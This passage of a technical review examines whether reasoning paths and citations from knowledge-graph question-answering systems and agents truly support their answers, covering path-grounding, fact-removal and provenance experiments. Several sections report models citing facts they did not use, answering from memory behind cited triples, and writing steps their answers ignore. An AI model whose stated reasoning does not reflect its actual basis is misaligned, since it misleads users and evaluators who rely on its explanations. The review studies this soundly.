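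A path can also exist in the graph without supporting the answer. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR followed the relation "children" to Thomas Ferguson, then "parents" to Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but having a child together doesn't show that two people are married. GCR's training examples are again shortest paths, which may encourage such shortcuts. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR found a real path to her government position and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane.

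The second model further weakens the link between the path and the answer. When Luo and colleagues left it out and used the provisional answers, precision (the share of given answers that are right) fell from 80.0 to 58.0 per cent on WebQSP and from 61.1 to 32.8 per cent on CWQ. So the second model rejects many wrong candidates. It may do so by judging the paths, or it may recognise the correct answer from its parametric knowledge and keep the path that happens to end there. The constraint applies only to the first model's paths, so we can't use it to tell which of these the second model does.

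Longer questions raise a similar doubt. GCR's tree holds paths of at most two triples, yet the system reached an F1 of 43.8 on CWQ questions that need three or more steps. No single path in the tree could contain the full derivation for these questions, so some of the correct answers must have come from a shortcut, several paths combined, or what the models already knew.

### Matching free reasoning to Freebase

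Nguyen and colleagues measured the gap between right answers and valid paths in models that had no graph at all. They asked six models to reason in short, structured steps, and compared each step with Freebase afterwards. A program turned every triple into a brief sentence, represented it as a vector, and retrieved the ten triples closest to the step. It scored them by a simple average:

match score = (vector similarity + subject match + object match) / 3

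The last two terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how fully the names of the triple's two entities appear in the step. If the triple matched to a step scored below 0.7, the program recorded a factual error. For the chain to be valid, each step also had to begin where the previous one ended, and the last step had to reach the correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues used 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set based on Freebase, and left out questions that need only one step. The figures below are F1 scores for the answers and for valid paths, with the difference between them:

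| | CWQ, answers | CWQ, paths | Gap | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, paths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen (14 billion) | 40.4 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna (33 billion) | 44.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 49.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
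| ChatGPT (size not published) | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

They conclude that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models can answer more questions without reasoning. The GrailQA figures fit this well, but the CWQ figures don't, since ChatGPT has a smaller gap than the smaller Qwen model and Vicuna has by far the largest.

The gap in points between the answer and path scores also tends to grow when the answers improve, even if the proportion of valid paths stays the same. The trend reverses when the scores are compared as a ratio. On CWQ, the path score was 60 per cent of the answer score for the smaller Qwen model and 74 per cent for ChatGPT, and on GrailQA the ratio rose from 12 to 18 per cent. These older models often gave right answers with invalid paths, but the study is weak evidence that larger models do so more often.

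The models were better at recognising a valid path than at writing one. When the prompt contained no examples, they correctly judged whether a path was valid, given the question and its answer, between 75 and 93 per cent of the time. They had most trouble with paths whose triples were true but in the wrong order.

### Reasons a path may be missing

A step with no match in Freebase isn't necessarily false, because the graph may lack the fact. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow" because the graph has no triple naming the actor. A model without a graph could have correctly written "William Roache", and the matching program could still have marked this as a factual error. Nguyen and colleagues list their assumption that the graph is complete as a limitation.

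The matching can also fail. Suppose a model writes "The country has a parliamentary system", meaning Israel. The vector similarity to the right triple might be 0.6, the object match 1.0 and the subject match 0.4, because the step doesn't name Israel. The average is 0.67, and the true step counts as an error. To see how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues had two experts check 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses. The experts accepted as valid about 14 per cent of the responses that the program had marked invalid. GrailQA had no such check, and its path scores of 1 to 4 may partly reflect matching errors.

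Some Freebase entities have no name, only a code, such as "m.0cr320w" in GCR's path for Anna Bligh. Without the constraint, a model would have to reproduce this code exactly for its path to count as real. This probably explains some of the drop in real paths when Luo and colleagues switched the constraint off, so 48.1 per cent may understate how often the model's reasoning was true.

### Training on explicit paths

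Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *KG-TRACES*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to produce a sequence of relations, a full path of triples, and a written explanation. In the explanation, the model labels each step as taken from the graph or inferred from what the model learned in training, and as useful or not for reaching the answer. It can also work without a graph by writing the triples itself.

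The labels' origin makes it doubtful that they show what the answer depended on. A larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, wrote the training explanations and their labels after receiving the correct answer and some possibly useful paths, so the smaller model learned to imitate another model's account of how one could reach a known answer. A separate test is needed to check whether the smaller model's labels show what its own answers depended on.

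Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures (first answer correct) do show how much the paths add:

| | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 before training | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Trained, no path | 76.6 | 56.5 |
| Trained, path written from memory | 76.8 | 59.4 |
| Trained, path retrieved from Freebase | 87.1 | 65.6 |

Roughly three quarters of the total improvement on WebQSP, and four fifths on CWQ, came before the model received any path. Retrieved paths added another 9 to 11 points, while paths written from memory added almost nothing on WebQSP and about 3 points on CWQ, where the questions are longer.

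On medical questions, which the model was not trained on, paths made the answers worse. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.80 without paths to about 0.75 with them. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the medical graph and to paths that did not lead to the answer. The drop suggests that the paths influenced the answers.

*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep unhelpful paths away from the language model. A graph neural network ranks entities by combining a measure of the route so far with an estimate of the remaining distance. If the question is which company competes with Amazon, a path linking Amazon to Walmart through investment in retail should rank above one linking them through a shared partner, Google. A second training stage teaches the language model to prefer the better paths. Liu and colleagues call the selected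 paths "important", but they train the ranking to give high scores to entities that are correct answers. A high rank therefore means that a path probably leads to the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the path.

### Checking each step

FiDeLiS, the system that Sui and colleagues built in response to RoG's errors, needs no training. At each step a search program proposes triples that continue the path, favouring those that resemble the question or lead on to others that do. A language model chooses among them and keeps several partial paths alive. It then makes two checks:

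- Does the new step follow from the earlier ones? If not, the system drops it.
- Do the steps together establish the answer to the question, rewritten as a statement? If so, the search stops.

All the triples in a FiDeLiS path come from the graph, so the path is grounded, as in GCR. The checks are meant to catch paths that exist in the graph but are irrelevant to the question. With GPT-3.5, they raised accuracy from 74.1 to 79.3 per cent on WebQSP and from 57.2 to 63.1 per cent on CWQ. With GPT-4, FiDeLiS reached 84.4 and 71.5 per cent. FiDeLiS needs about 11 calls to the language model per question on WebQSP and 15 on CWQ, compared with two for RoG or GCR.

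The checker is also a language model, though, and can make mistakes or draw on facts that aren't in the path. It may accept a path as proof because it can already produce the answer without the path. On CWQ, FiDeLiS's paths averaged 2.8 steps and the reference paths averaged 3.2, so FiDeLiS may sometimes have stopped too soon.

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) extends step-by-step checking to models that search through documents. It separates three requirements that can fail independently: the documents must cover the question, the reasoning must do what the question asks, and the documents must support the reasoning. By these criteria, the source supports GCR's path for Anna Bligh, but the path doesn't do what the question asks. In a sample of 500 runs from each of three question sets, error-free runs became rarer as the questions required more steps.

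### Testing whether the written path is used

A path can pass all these checks without having affected the answer. An evaluator can test for an effect by removing facts from the prompt or by editing what the model has written, as Somov and colleagues did with checklists and execution traces. They corrected wrong structures and falsified correct ones. In the Russell case, an evaluator could change "Mobile" to "Tampa" in the true path and ask the model to answer again. If it still answered "Mobile", the path would not be its reason.

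Such edits can mislead, as removal can, because the answer may change only because the altered text disturbs the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore intervenes on the model's internal activations. It uses artificial tasks in which each intervention has a known correct result, and counts a step as used only if the answer changes to that exact result. By this stricter standard, the usual text-editing test overstates how often models use their written steps. The more capable of the two models tested relied on its steps more consistently. As the tasks became harder, the weaker model wrote steps that it didn't use to reach its answer. The tasks don't involve Freebase, so the result only suggests what the same test might find for Freebase paths.

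*The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate answering stage, so the answer depends on the path by design. At each entity, the program lists the relations that lead onward, and a small language model chooses one and decides whether to stop. The entity where it stops is the answer. The paper scores both the answer and the distance between the chosen path and the intended one, and the two scores sometimes favour different models. A model can still reach the right person by the wrong relations, as GCR did when it found Ferguson's wife through his son.

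## Removing facts from the graph to see whether the answer changes

Two experiments from 2026 applied the removal test to language models that receive a graph as input, answer from its facts and cite some of them. One gave the model a fixed list of triples, and the other let the model explore a graph by itself.

### GraphRAG and its agentic form

The name GraphRAG, in which RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, comes from a Microsoft system for summarising large collections of documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) described the system in *From Local to Global*. A language model reads the documents in chunks and extracts entities and relationships, such as "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip". A program joins these into a graph and divides it into communities of closely connected entities, and the model writes a summary of each community. To answer a broad question, the model drafts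 partial answers from the summaries and combines them.

Researchers now use the name GraphRAG more loosely. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) apply it to any system that organises its sources as a graph and adds selected nodes, paths or subgraphs to the prompt. Usually the system retrieves once, before the model starts to answer. In the agentic form, the model requests a search, reads the result, and decides whether to search again or answer. Fan and colleagues found that repeated searching narrowed GraphRAG's lead over plain document retrieval, but GraphRAG still did better on questions that combine several facts.

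When a model retrieves facts only once, an evaluator knows exactly which facts it received. But an agent's later searches depend on what it has already read, so removing one fact can change them.

### Fifty triples and two prompts

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tests six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each question comes with a database query that finds its answer. The triples this query passes through, 23 on average, are called the answer path. Other true facts about nearby entities bring the prompt up to 50 triples. The study uses no retrieval program, so its results concern only how models use the facts they are given.

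One prompt, called strict, tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and then list the triples it used. The other, called permissive, lets the model combine the facts with its own knowledge. The score compares the words of the answer with the words of the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Tom Hooper" and the model writes "Hooper", its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The average scores were:

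| Facts in the prompt | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer path and related facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Answer path and unrelated facts | 0.583 | – |
| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

(The second row covers only four of the models, which also averaged 0.579 with related facts. The 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which asked the models to answer as well as they could.)

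In the second row, every triple off the answer path comes from another question. For the question about the director of *The King's Speech*, the two film triples would remain, but facts about a university in Seoul might replace those about Hooper's other films. This made no measurable difference, even on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, where the change was +0.015 (95 per cent interval −0.035 to +0.066). The path fills almost half the prompt on average, so even the most altered prompts were about half relevant.

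Removing the path as well lowered scores sharply. On the questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, about two thirds of the set, the models averaged 0.710 with the right facts and 0.231 without a graph, so the facts clearly contributed to many answers.

Comparisons between the two columns are unreliable, because the strict prompt also imposes a layout that the scoring program reads more easily. The strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 when the facts were correct and the program's backup method for free-form text was on, but to raise it by 0.039 when the backup was off. Both differences were statistically significant, and Canedo concludes that the experiment can't measure how much the instruction reduces the score.

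### Correct answers and citations from memory

With the permissive prompt and the wrong facts, the models still scored 0.231. They averaged 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. The wrong facts contained no path to the answer, so the correct answers must have come from parametric knowledge.

A model can also draw on the same knowledge when the graph's facts are correct. As in the Berlin example, it could recall that the director of *The King's Speech* is "British" and then cite the two film triples without having used them.

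Under the strict prompt, models given no facts scored 0.035, although they could answer many of the questions, so they were following the instruction to use only what they were given. A model under this prompt might still recall an answer from memory and give it only if a matching triple is present. Removing the triple would then change the output, and the removal test would count the triple as necessary, even if the model had used it only to decide whether to answer.

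Canedo also reports a score called "evidence faithfulness":

score = cited triples found in the prompt / all cited triples

This measures whether the citations are grounded, so the model that recalled "British" and then copied the film triples would score 1. The score also depends on how well the program matches text. For one of the seven notations Canedo used for the triples, the score was initially 0.686 because the program didn't recognise facts that models cited in that notation's style. Correcting this raised the score to 0.839.

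The score fell from 0.914 to 0.888 when unrelated facts replaced the related ones. Canedo attributes the drop to models citing irrelevant triples more often. But the definition above counts an irrelevant triple as a match if it is in the prompt, so this can't fully explain the drop.

The strict prompt puts the answer before the citations, so the written citations cannot have influenced the answer. When Canedo reversed the order, the citations improved slightly, with the grounding score rising by 0.028, but the answer score fell by 0.021.

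A model's memory can hide a failed retrieval in the same way. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) ran 96 artificial questions of the form "how are X and Y related?" through five retrieval methods. In 70 of the 480 runs, the method retrieved fewer than half of the entities named in the question. The retrieved graph contained all the answer entities in only 44 per cent of these 70 runs, yet the model answered correctly in 77 per cent. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which accepted any one correct answer but required every answer entity to be in the graph. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models given graph facts often remained highly confident when the retrieved subgraph was incomplete or unreliable, so a model's confidence is not a reliable sign that retrieval succeeded.

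Replacing a fact with a false one gives more information than removing it, because the model's memory and the graph then lead to different answers. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,028 LC-QuAD 2.0 questions, each with four answer options and five versions of its graph. For the question of which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris, the original graph leads to the euro and the swapped version leads to the French franc. A model that chooses the franc has probably followed the graph. In one run with a Qwen 3.5 model, the system chose the answer supported by the graph on 60.9 per cent of original graphs and 42.4 per cent of swapped ones, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The graph therefore influenced many answers, but the model often did not follow it when its facts had changed.

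### A comparison that Canedo retracted

An early version of Canedo's experiment seemed to show that correct facts make hard questions harder. The models with facts had the strict prompt, while the models without facts were free to answer from memory. The apparent harm came from comparing a model that was not allowed to use its memory with one that was. The table gives the change in F1 from adding the facts, by the number of relations in the question's query:

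| Prompt with facts / without facts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict / unrestricted (retracted) | gain | gain | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Strict / strict | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |
| Permissive / unrestricted | +0.699 | +0.234 | +0.061 | −0.120 |

When both sides of the comparison used the strict prompt, the facts helped on questions with up to three relations. The gain for four relations is based on 12 questions and could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

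Canedo limits the retraction to the original comparison because of the last row. Facts may still do some harm when a model is free to use its memory, although the prompts in that row also differ slightly. Poor facts are a likely cause. All questions with three or more relations come from a second set, QALD-10, and only 16 of its 43 graphs contain the full answer. The supposedly correct facts for "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" are about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, because a program picked the wrong Alexander.

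The strict comparison overstates how much the facts would help a model that already has the answer, because it measures their benefit to a model that is not allowed to use its memory.

### An agent that visits twelve entities and cites two

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested the citations themselves. They chose 30 questions that require several facts, and built a graph of 1,815 entities from 275 short paragraphs, some relevant and some misleading. A Mistral model with 119 billion weights explored the graph using tools that search for entities, list their neighbours and open the linked passages, then submitted an answer with citations. Terrenzi and colleagues excluded the five questions that the model answered correctly without the graph, leaving 25.

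On average the agent visited 11.9 entities and cited 1.9. The citations are therefore an incomplete record of what the model read, and any of the other ten entities could have influenced the answer. These citations could still be faithful, because a search tool may list an entity that the model never uses. An agent's log records only what the agent opened, whereas a database can record which facts produced a result, in what are called provenance formulas.

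Commercial search has a similar gap between the pages a model reads and the pages it cites. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of 10 relevant web pages per answer and left a median of 5 uncited. OpenAI's models appeared to have no gap, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that the logs for these models listed only cited pages. If so, an outsider could not tell what else the models had read.

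For each question, Terrenzi and colleagues sorted the entities into cited, visited but uncited, and unvisited. They then altered the graph in six ways and started a fresh agent each time:

- **Cited removed:** the cited entities are gone and the rest of the graph remains.
- **Random removed:** the same number of uncited items are gone.
- **Only cited kept:** every other entity is gone.
- **Only cited text kept:** the agent can see every entity and its links, but can open passages only for the cited ones.
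- **Uncited removed:** the entities that the agent visited but did not cite are gone.
- **Uncited masked:** those entities remain, but the agent can't read their passages or descriptions.

They ran these tests on the ordinary agent and two restricted ones. The "visited-only" agent may cite only entities it has visited. The "evidence-first" agent must submit its evidence and have it checked before it can answer, which is meant to prevent the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. A fourth system retrieves once, without an agent. The percentages of correct answers were:

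| | Ordinary agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only | Single retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered graph | 76 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Cited removed | 36 | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| Random removed | 84 | 76 | 80 | 59 |
| Only cited kept | 68 | 28 | 24 | 48 |
| Only cited text kept | 72 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Uncited removed | 68 | 68 | 60 | 56 |
| Uncited masked | 72 | 60 | 52 | 40 |

Removing about two cited entities cut the ordinary agent's accuracy from 76 to 36 per cent, while removing the same number of random items did not lower it. Entities the agent visited but did not cite are a better comparison than random items, which it may never have needed to pass near. Removing about ten visited but uncited entities lowered accuracy only to 68 per cent, so the citations identified much of the evidence that mattered most.

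Six of the 19 originally correct answers stayed correct without the cited entities. The graph may have contained the same fact elsewhere, or the agent may have relied on memory. Excluding the five questions that the model answered unaided doesn't fully rule out memory, because a name or date in the graph can prompt a model to recall something that the question alone did not.

### What 25 questions can show

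One question is worth four percentage points here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow for small samples. Among the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p of n questions, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the ordinary agent, this gives 57 to 89 per cent on the unaltered graph, 48 to 83 with only the cited entities, and 20 to 55 without them. The agent attempted the same 25 questions each time, so it is more informative to count the answers that changed between right and wrong. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if gains and losses were equally likely:

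| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, cited removed | 13 | 3 | 2% |
| Ordinary agent, only cited kept | 5 | 3 | 73% |
| Evidence-first, only cited kept | 13 | 0 | 0.02% |
| Visited-only, only cited kept | 13 | 1 | 0.2% |

The sample is large enough to show that removing the cited entities harms the ordinary agent, but not whether keeping only those entities does, because the drop from 76 to 68 per cent is a net loss of two questions. Removing the uncited entities also led to a net loss of two. The rise to 84 per cent after random removal is a net gain of two, so it only weakly supports Terrenzi and colleagues' suggestion that removal may help by reducing noise. They also list the sample size as a limitation.

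A fresh agent may also give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the graph. Khan and Bhuyan, who moved citations by planting words, argue that anyone who edits an input and counts changed outputs should also report the result for the unedited input. Terrenzi and colleagues don't report a second run on the unaltered graph. The nearest substitute is random removal, which changed about 31 per cent of the ordinary agent's answers. Keeping only the cited entities changed not much more, at 40 per cent.

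### When the agent must give evidence first

The restricted agents differ much more clearly from the ordinary one. With only the cited entities left, the evidence-first agent fell from 80 to 28 per cent and the visited-only agent from 72 to 24. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute this to lost context, since the agent uses surrounding entities and links to navigate the graph even if it doesn't cite them.

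In support of this explanation, the evidence-first agent's accuracy recovered to 60 per cent when it could see the whole graph again but could open passages only for the cited entities. But the visible entities still had their descriptions, which may state useful facts, so the links alone may not have caused the recovery.

The rules may account for some of the fall. The evidence-first agent must get its evidence accepted, so in a graph reduced to two entities it may be unable to submit an answer it would otherwise have given. The ordinary agent could still guess or answer from memory. Its 68 per cent would then be too high a measure of how sufficient its citations were, and 28 per cent would be too low a measure of what the evidence-first agent could have answered from its own citations. Counting refused submissions separately from wrong answers would help show how much of the fall comes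 from the rules.

### Necessity and sufficiency in the two experiments

The experiments appear to disagree about sufficiency. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that cited evidence is often necessary but not sufficient, while Canedo found that the answer path was enough. On 77 questions tested with prompts of three sizes, the models scored 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and none of the differences was significant. An earlier comparison made the path alone look worse only because it tested the three sizes on different questions.

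Canedo kept the path that a database query needs, which contains every required fact wherever the graph is complete. Terrenzi and colleagues instead kept what the agent cited, which was about two entities for a question that needs several facts. An explanation can therefore fail their test because the agent left something out, even though a complete path would have passed. Canedo did not remove the triples that the models cited, so that experiment can't show whether the citations were faithful.

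The two designs also differ in what happens after a removal. Canedo's models receive a fixed prompt, so a lower score reflects the missing facts and the model's response to their absence. An agent may also become unable to reach facts that are still in the graph. The single-retrieval system is the closest to an intermediate case, though it also retrieves again from the altered graph. Its score fell from 60 to 28 per cent when the cited entities were removed, and to 48 per cent when only those entities were kept.

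The results agree more closely on whether the facts are necessary. Removing the answer path or the cited entities hurt performance badly, while replacing or removing other material hurt it much less. This supports the graph as an explanation better than the ConceptNet experiments did, where models kept most of their accuracy with altered facts. The questions probably explain much of the difference, since a specific fact about a film or a politician is harder to guess than where a child would sit.

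Pham and colleagues tested necessity with a smaller cut, removing one triple from the answer path and leaving the related facts. The correct choice was then "Insufficient information to answer", and the Qwen model chose it 55 per cent of the time. When they added a guide that marked which facts were relevant, accuracy improved on every graph that still supported an answer but fell to 47 per cent on the cut graphs, probably because the guide encouraged the model to answer from facts that were relevant but insufficient. A separate check on whether the graph as a whole supported an answer raised accuracy on the cut graphs to 68 per cent. Even the 55 per cent may overstate how well the model detects missing facts, because about 99 per cent of the cut graphs contained an entity labelled "Unknown", which could have revealed the gap.

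## Answers computed by a database query that records the facts it used

When a developer places graph facts in a prompt, finding out which ones the model used requires an experiment. A database that computes the answer can record the facts it uses. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) describes a question-answering system that does this. A language model still turns documents into a graph and questions into queries, but the query result is the final answer. If the query finds nothing, the system gives no answer.

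### From a document to an answer

The system works in five steps:

1. A language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) reads each paragraph and writes triples. From "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" it can write (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese). It also quotes the words that support each part of the triple.
2. A conventional program searches the paragraph for each quotation and records its exact character positions. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction, and it doesn't accept a quotation that it still can't find as exact evidence.
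3. The system gives each triple an identifier linked to its paragraph and quotations. If two paragraphs state the same fact, it keeps two copies with different identifiers.
4. The language model translates the question into SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs of triples.
5. A program called NPCS rewrites the query so that the database returns both the answer and a formula naming the triples behind it.

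For a question about the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*, a simplified query might be:

```
SELECT ?nationality WHERE {
    Kafr_Kasem   director      ?person .
    ?person      nationality   ?nationality .
}
```

The question marks are unknowns, and the same person must fit both lines. The database returns "Lebanese" with the formula id1 ⊗ id2, which means it used these two triples together. A user can select either identifier and see the highlighted words in the source paragraph.

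### Provenance polynomials

Formulas of this kind come from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. Every fact has its own variable. Multiplication joins facts that the query uses together, and addition joins alternative derivations of the same answer. Hernández, Galárraga and Hose (2021), in *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting*, showed how to obtain the formulas from existing SPARQL databases without modifying them. Their example includes these five facts:

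```
s12:  Gabriela Mistral --occupation--> writer
s13:  Gabriela Mistral --award-------> Nobel Prize in Literature
s22:  Olga Tokarczuk   --occupation--> writer
s23:  Olga Tokarczuk   --award-------> Nobel Prize in Literature
s24:  Olga Tokarczuk   --occupation--> novelist
```

The query asks for people who have an occupation and have won the prize. Tokarczuk qualifies in two ways, because the graph lists two occupations for her:

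Mistral: s12 × s13

Tokarczuk: s23 × (s22 + s24)

Setting a fact's variable to 0 and all the others to 1 shows the effect of deleting that fact. If the result is above zero, the person is still an answer, and the result equals the number of remaining derivations.

| Deleted | Mistral | Tokarczuk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 |
| s22 (writer) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × (0 + 1) = 1 |
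| s22 and s24 (both occupations) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| s23 (Tokarczuk's prize) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × (1 + 1) = 0 |

The prize is therefore necessary evidence for Tokarczuk. Neither occupation is necessary, but the query needs at least one of them. An evaluator who removed one fact at a time would miss this, as with the duplicate facts about Tom Hooper's nationality, whereas the formula shows it without further tests. Unfamiliar inputs are also not a problem, because a database applies the same rules to a graph with missing facts as to a complete one. The calculation assumes that the query stays the same. If the language model had to write a new query for the altered graph, the answer could change for reasons other than the missing facts.

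A list of the facts used would contain less information than a formula. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers each use facts r and s, but their formulas are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The term 2s² stands for two derivations that each use s twice. Deleting r makes the first formula zero but leaves 2s² in the second, so only the second answer survives, even though both answers have the same list of facts.

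The formulas can also show how far to trust an answer when the facts are uncertain, as they are when a program has extracted them from text. Wu, Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQLcirc*, give the example of a query for drugs that aspirin reaches in three interactions. It finds omeprazole by two routes that share their last fact, p3:

p1 × p2 × p3 + p4 × p5 × p3

The routes have probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471, and the probability that at least one holds is 0.774. It would be 0.831 if the routes were independent, but both fail if p3 is false. The paper also notes that NPCS doesn't cover queries that follow a relation any number of times, such as a search for all of someone's ancestors.

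Queries for things that lack a property need a form of subtraction. Suppose the query asks for prize winners who are not novelists. Hernández and colleagues write Tokarczuk's formula as s23 ⊖ s24, which is zero whenever s24 is present. Deleting s24 would add her to the answers. Her inclusion would then depend on the absence of a fact, which is a weak basis if a language model built the graph, because the model may have missed the fact.

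### Traces for 400 questions

El Amrani and Galárraga tested their system on 200 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two collections whose questions combine facts from several passages. They counted a trace as complete if every identifier in the formula led to a triple and to matching words in the source.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
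| Query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| Complete trace | 193 | 118 | 311 |

So 95 per cent of the answers had a complete trace. The other 16, all from MuSiQue, came without a readable formula.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the system would handle a new question, because the model had the question, the expected answer and the reasoning behind it both when it built the graph and when it wrote the query. It also received the relevant passages, so the system didn't have to search for them. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge that this set-up doesn't establish how well the method generalises. For comparison, they cite KAG, which also builds its graph from documents. KAG answered from the graph in 34 per cent of cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18 per cent on MuSiQue, and searched the text when the graph gave no result.

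The table counts both correct and incorrect answers. A complete trace guarantees only that the quoted words exist and that the database used the triples attached to them, so the answer can still be wrong.

### Correct answers with faulty support

In two of the cases that El Amrani and Galárraga inspected, the answer was correct and the trace was complete, but there was still a mistake. One question asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* comes from. The system answered "India" and cited the word "Indian", which is in the source at the recorded position. But the sentence describes the film as Indian, not the director. The language model made this error when it extracted the triple, and the database then used the triple correctly.

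The other question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed. The query returned 1986 from two triples, and the source supported both. The publisher was Acornsoft, but the query used no triple that established this, so deleting such a triple would not have changed the answer. The language model, which had been given the expected reasoning, may have supplied the link between Acornsoft and the game.

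In both cases the formula faithfully explains the database's step, but not why the language model took "Indian" to describe the director or left the publisher out of the query. Programs that run on scene graphs have the same limitation, since a neural network has to build the graph first. The trace does let a reader find the mistake by comparing the highlighted words with the triple and the query with the question. El Amrani and Galárraga don't report how often such mistakes occurred among the 311 traces.

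A trace can also reveal errors in the benchmark. For a question about the Caledon River, the benchmark lists two passages as necessary, but the formula led to a single passage that contained both required facts.

A query that finds nothing produces no formula to inspect. The system returned no answer to a question about when Aldobrandino's father was born, although the graph contained both the father and his date of birth. The model had created two identifiers for the same man and attached one fact to each. El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by reading the graph and query directly.

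An explanation may omit facts from a correct record. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether the facts in a graph support a finding and whether the explanation sent to the user contains enough of those facts. The explanations were sufficient for 19 of 21 financial findings. The other two left out trading volumes that the findings depended on, and were sufficient after repair.

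### When the model takes the last step itself

In GraphRAGProv, the database computes the answer from the query, whereas in the editing experiments of Somov and colleagues, the language model had to produce the answer itself from the structure it had written (a checklist, query or execution trace). The tasks were marking chemistry answers, checking claims against evidence, checking claims against tables, and predicting the output of short programs.

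In one programming example, the call f(3) runs this code:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

A correct trace records y = 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change the trace to y = 7, a model that relies on it should answer 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably worked from the code instead of the trace. In one of the chemistry cases, the checklist had seven items marked true and the model gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should.

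Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

consistency = share of cases where the original answer follows from the original structure

strong faithfulness = share of cases where that holds and the new answer also follows from the edited structure

A model can score well on the first measure, "in-distribution faithfulness", by solving the problem separately and arriving at the same answer. The gap between the two scores measures how often an edit breaks that agreement. Averaged over the models, the gap was roughly 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which uses tables, it was only about 7 points, but the models' verdicts there already agreed with their own queries less than a third of the time.

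Models more often followed an edit that made a correct structure wrong than one that made a wrong structure right, which makes correcting a model's reasoning a less promising way to fix its answer. Telling the models to treat the structure as the most reliable source had small and inconsistent effects. Further training on examples of following the edits helped more, raising strong faithfulness from 52 to 73 per cent for one model on chemistry marking. On fact-checking, the same model's strong faithfulness stayed at about 30 per cent, even as its accuracy rose from 63 to 92 per cent.

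When an external tool calculated the answer from the structure, the remaining gap was below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble writing the tool call correctly on chemistry marking, where their gaps were 26 and 18 points. The exact size of the improvement on fact-checking is unclear because the paper gives two starting gaps for the same model, 41 and 63 points.

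Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to models' difficulty in calculating an answer from the structure, but they conclude that the stronger models bypassed the trace on code. The tool experiment can't separate these explanations well, because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the bypass. With the tool, the test measures only whether the model passes on the structure it was given.

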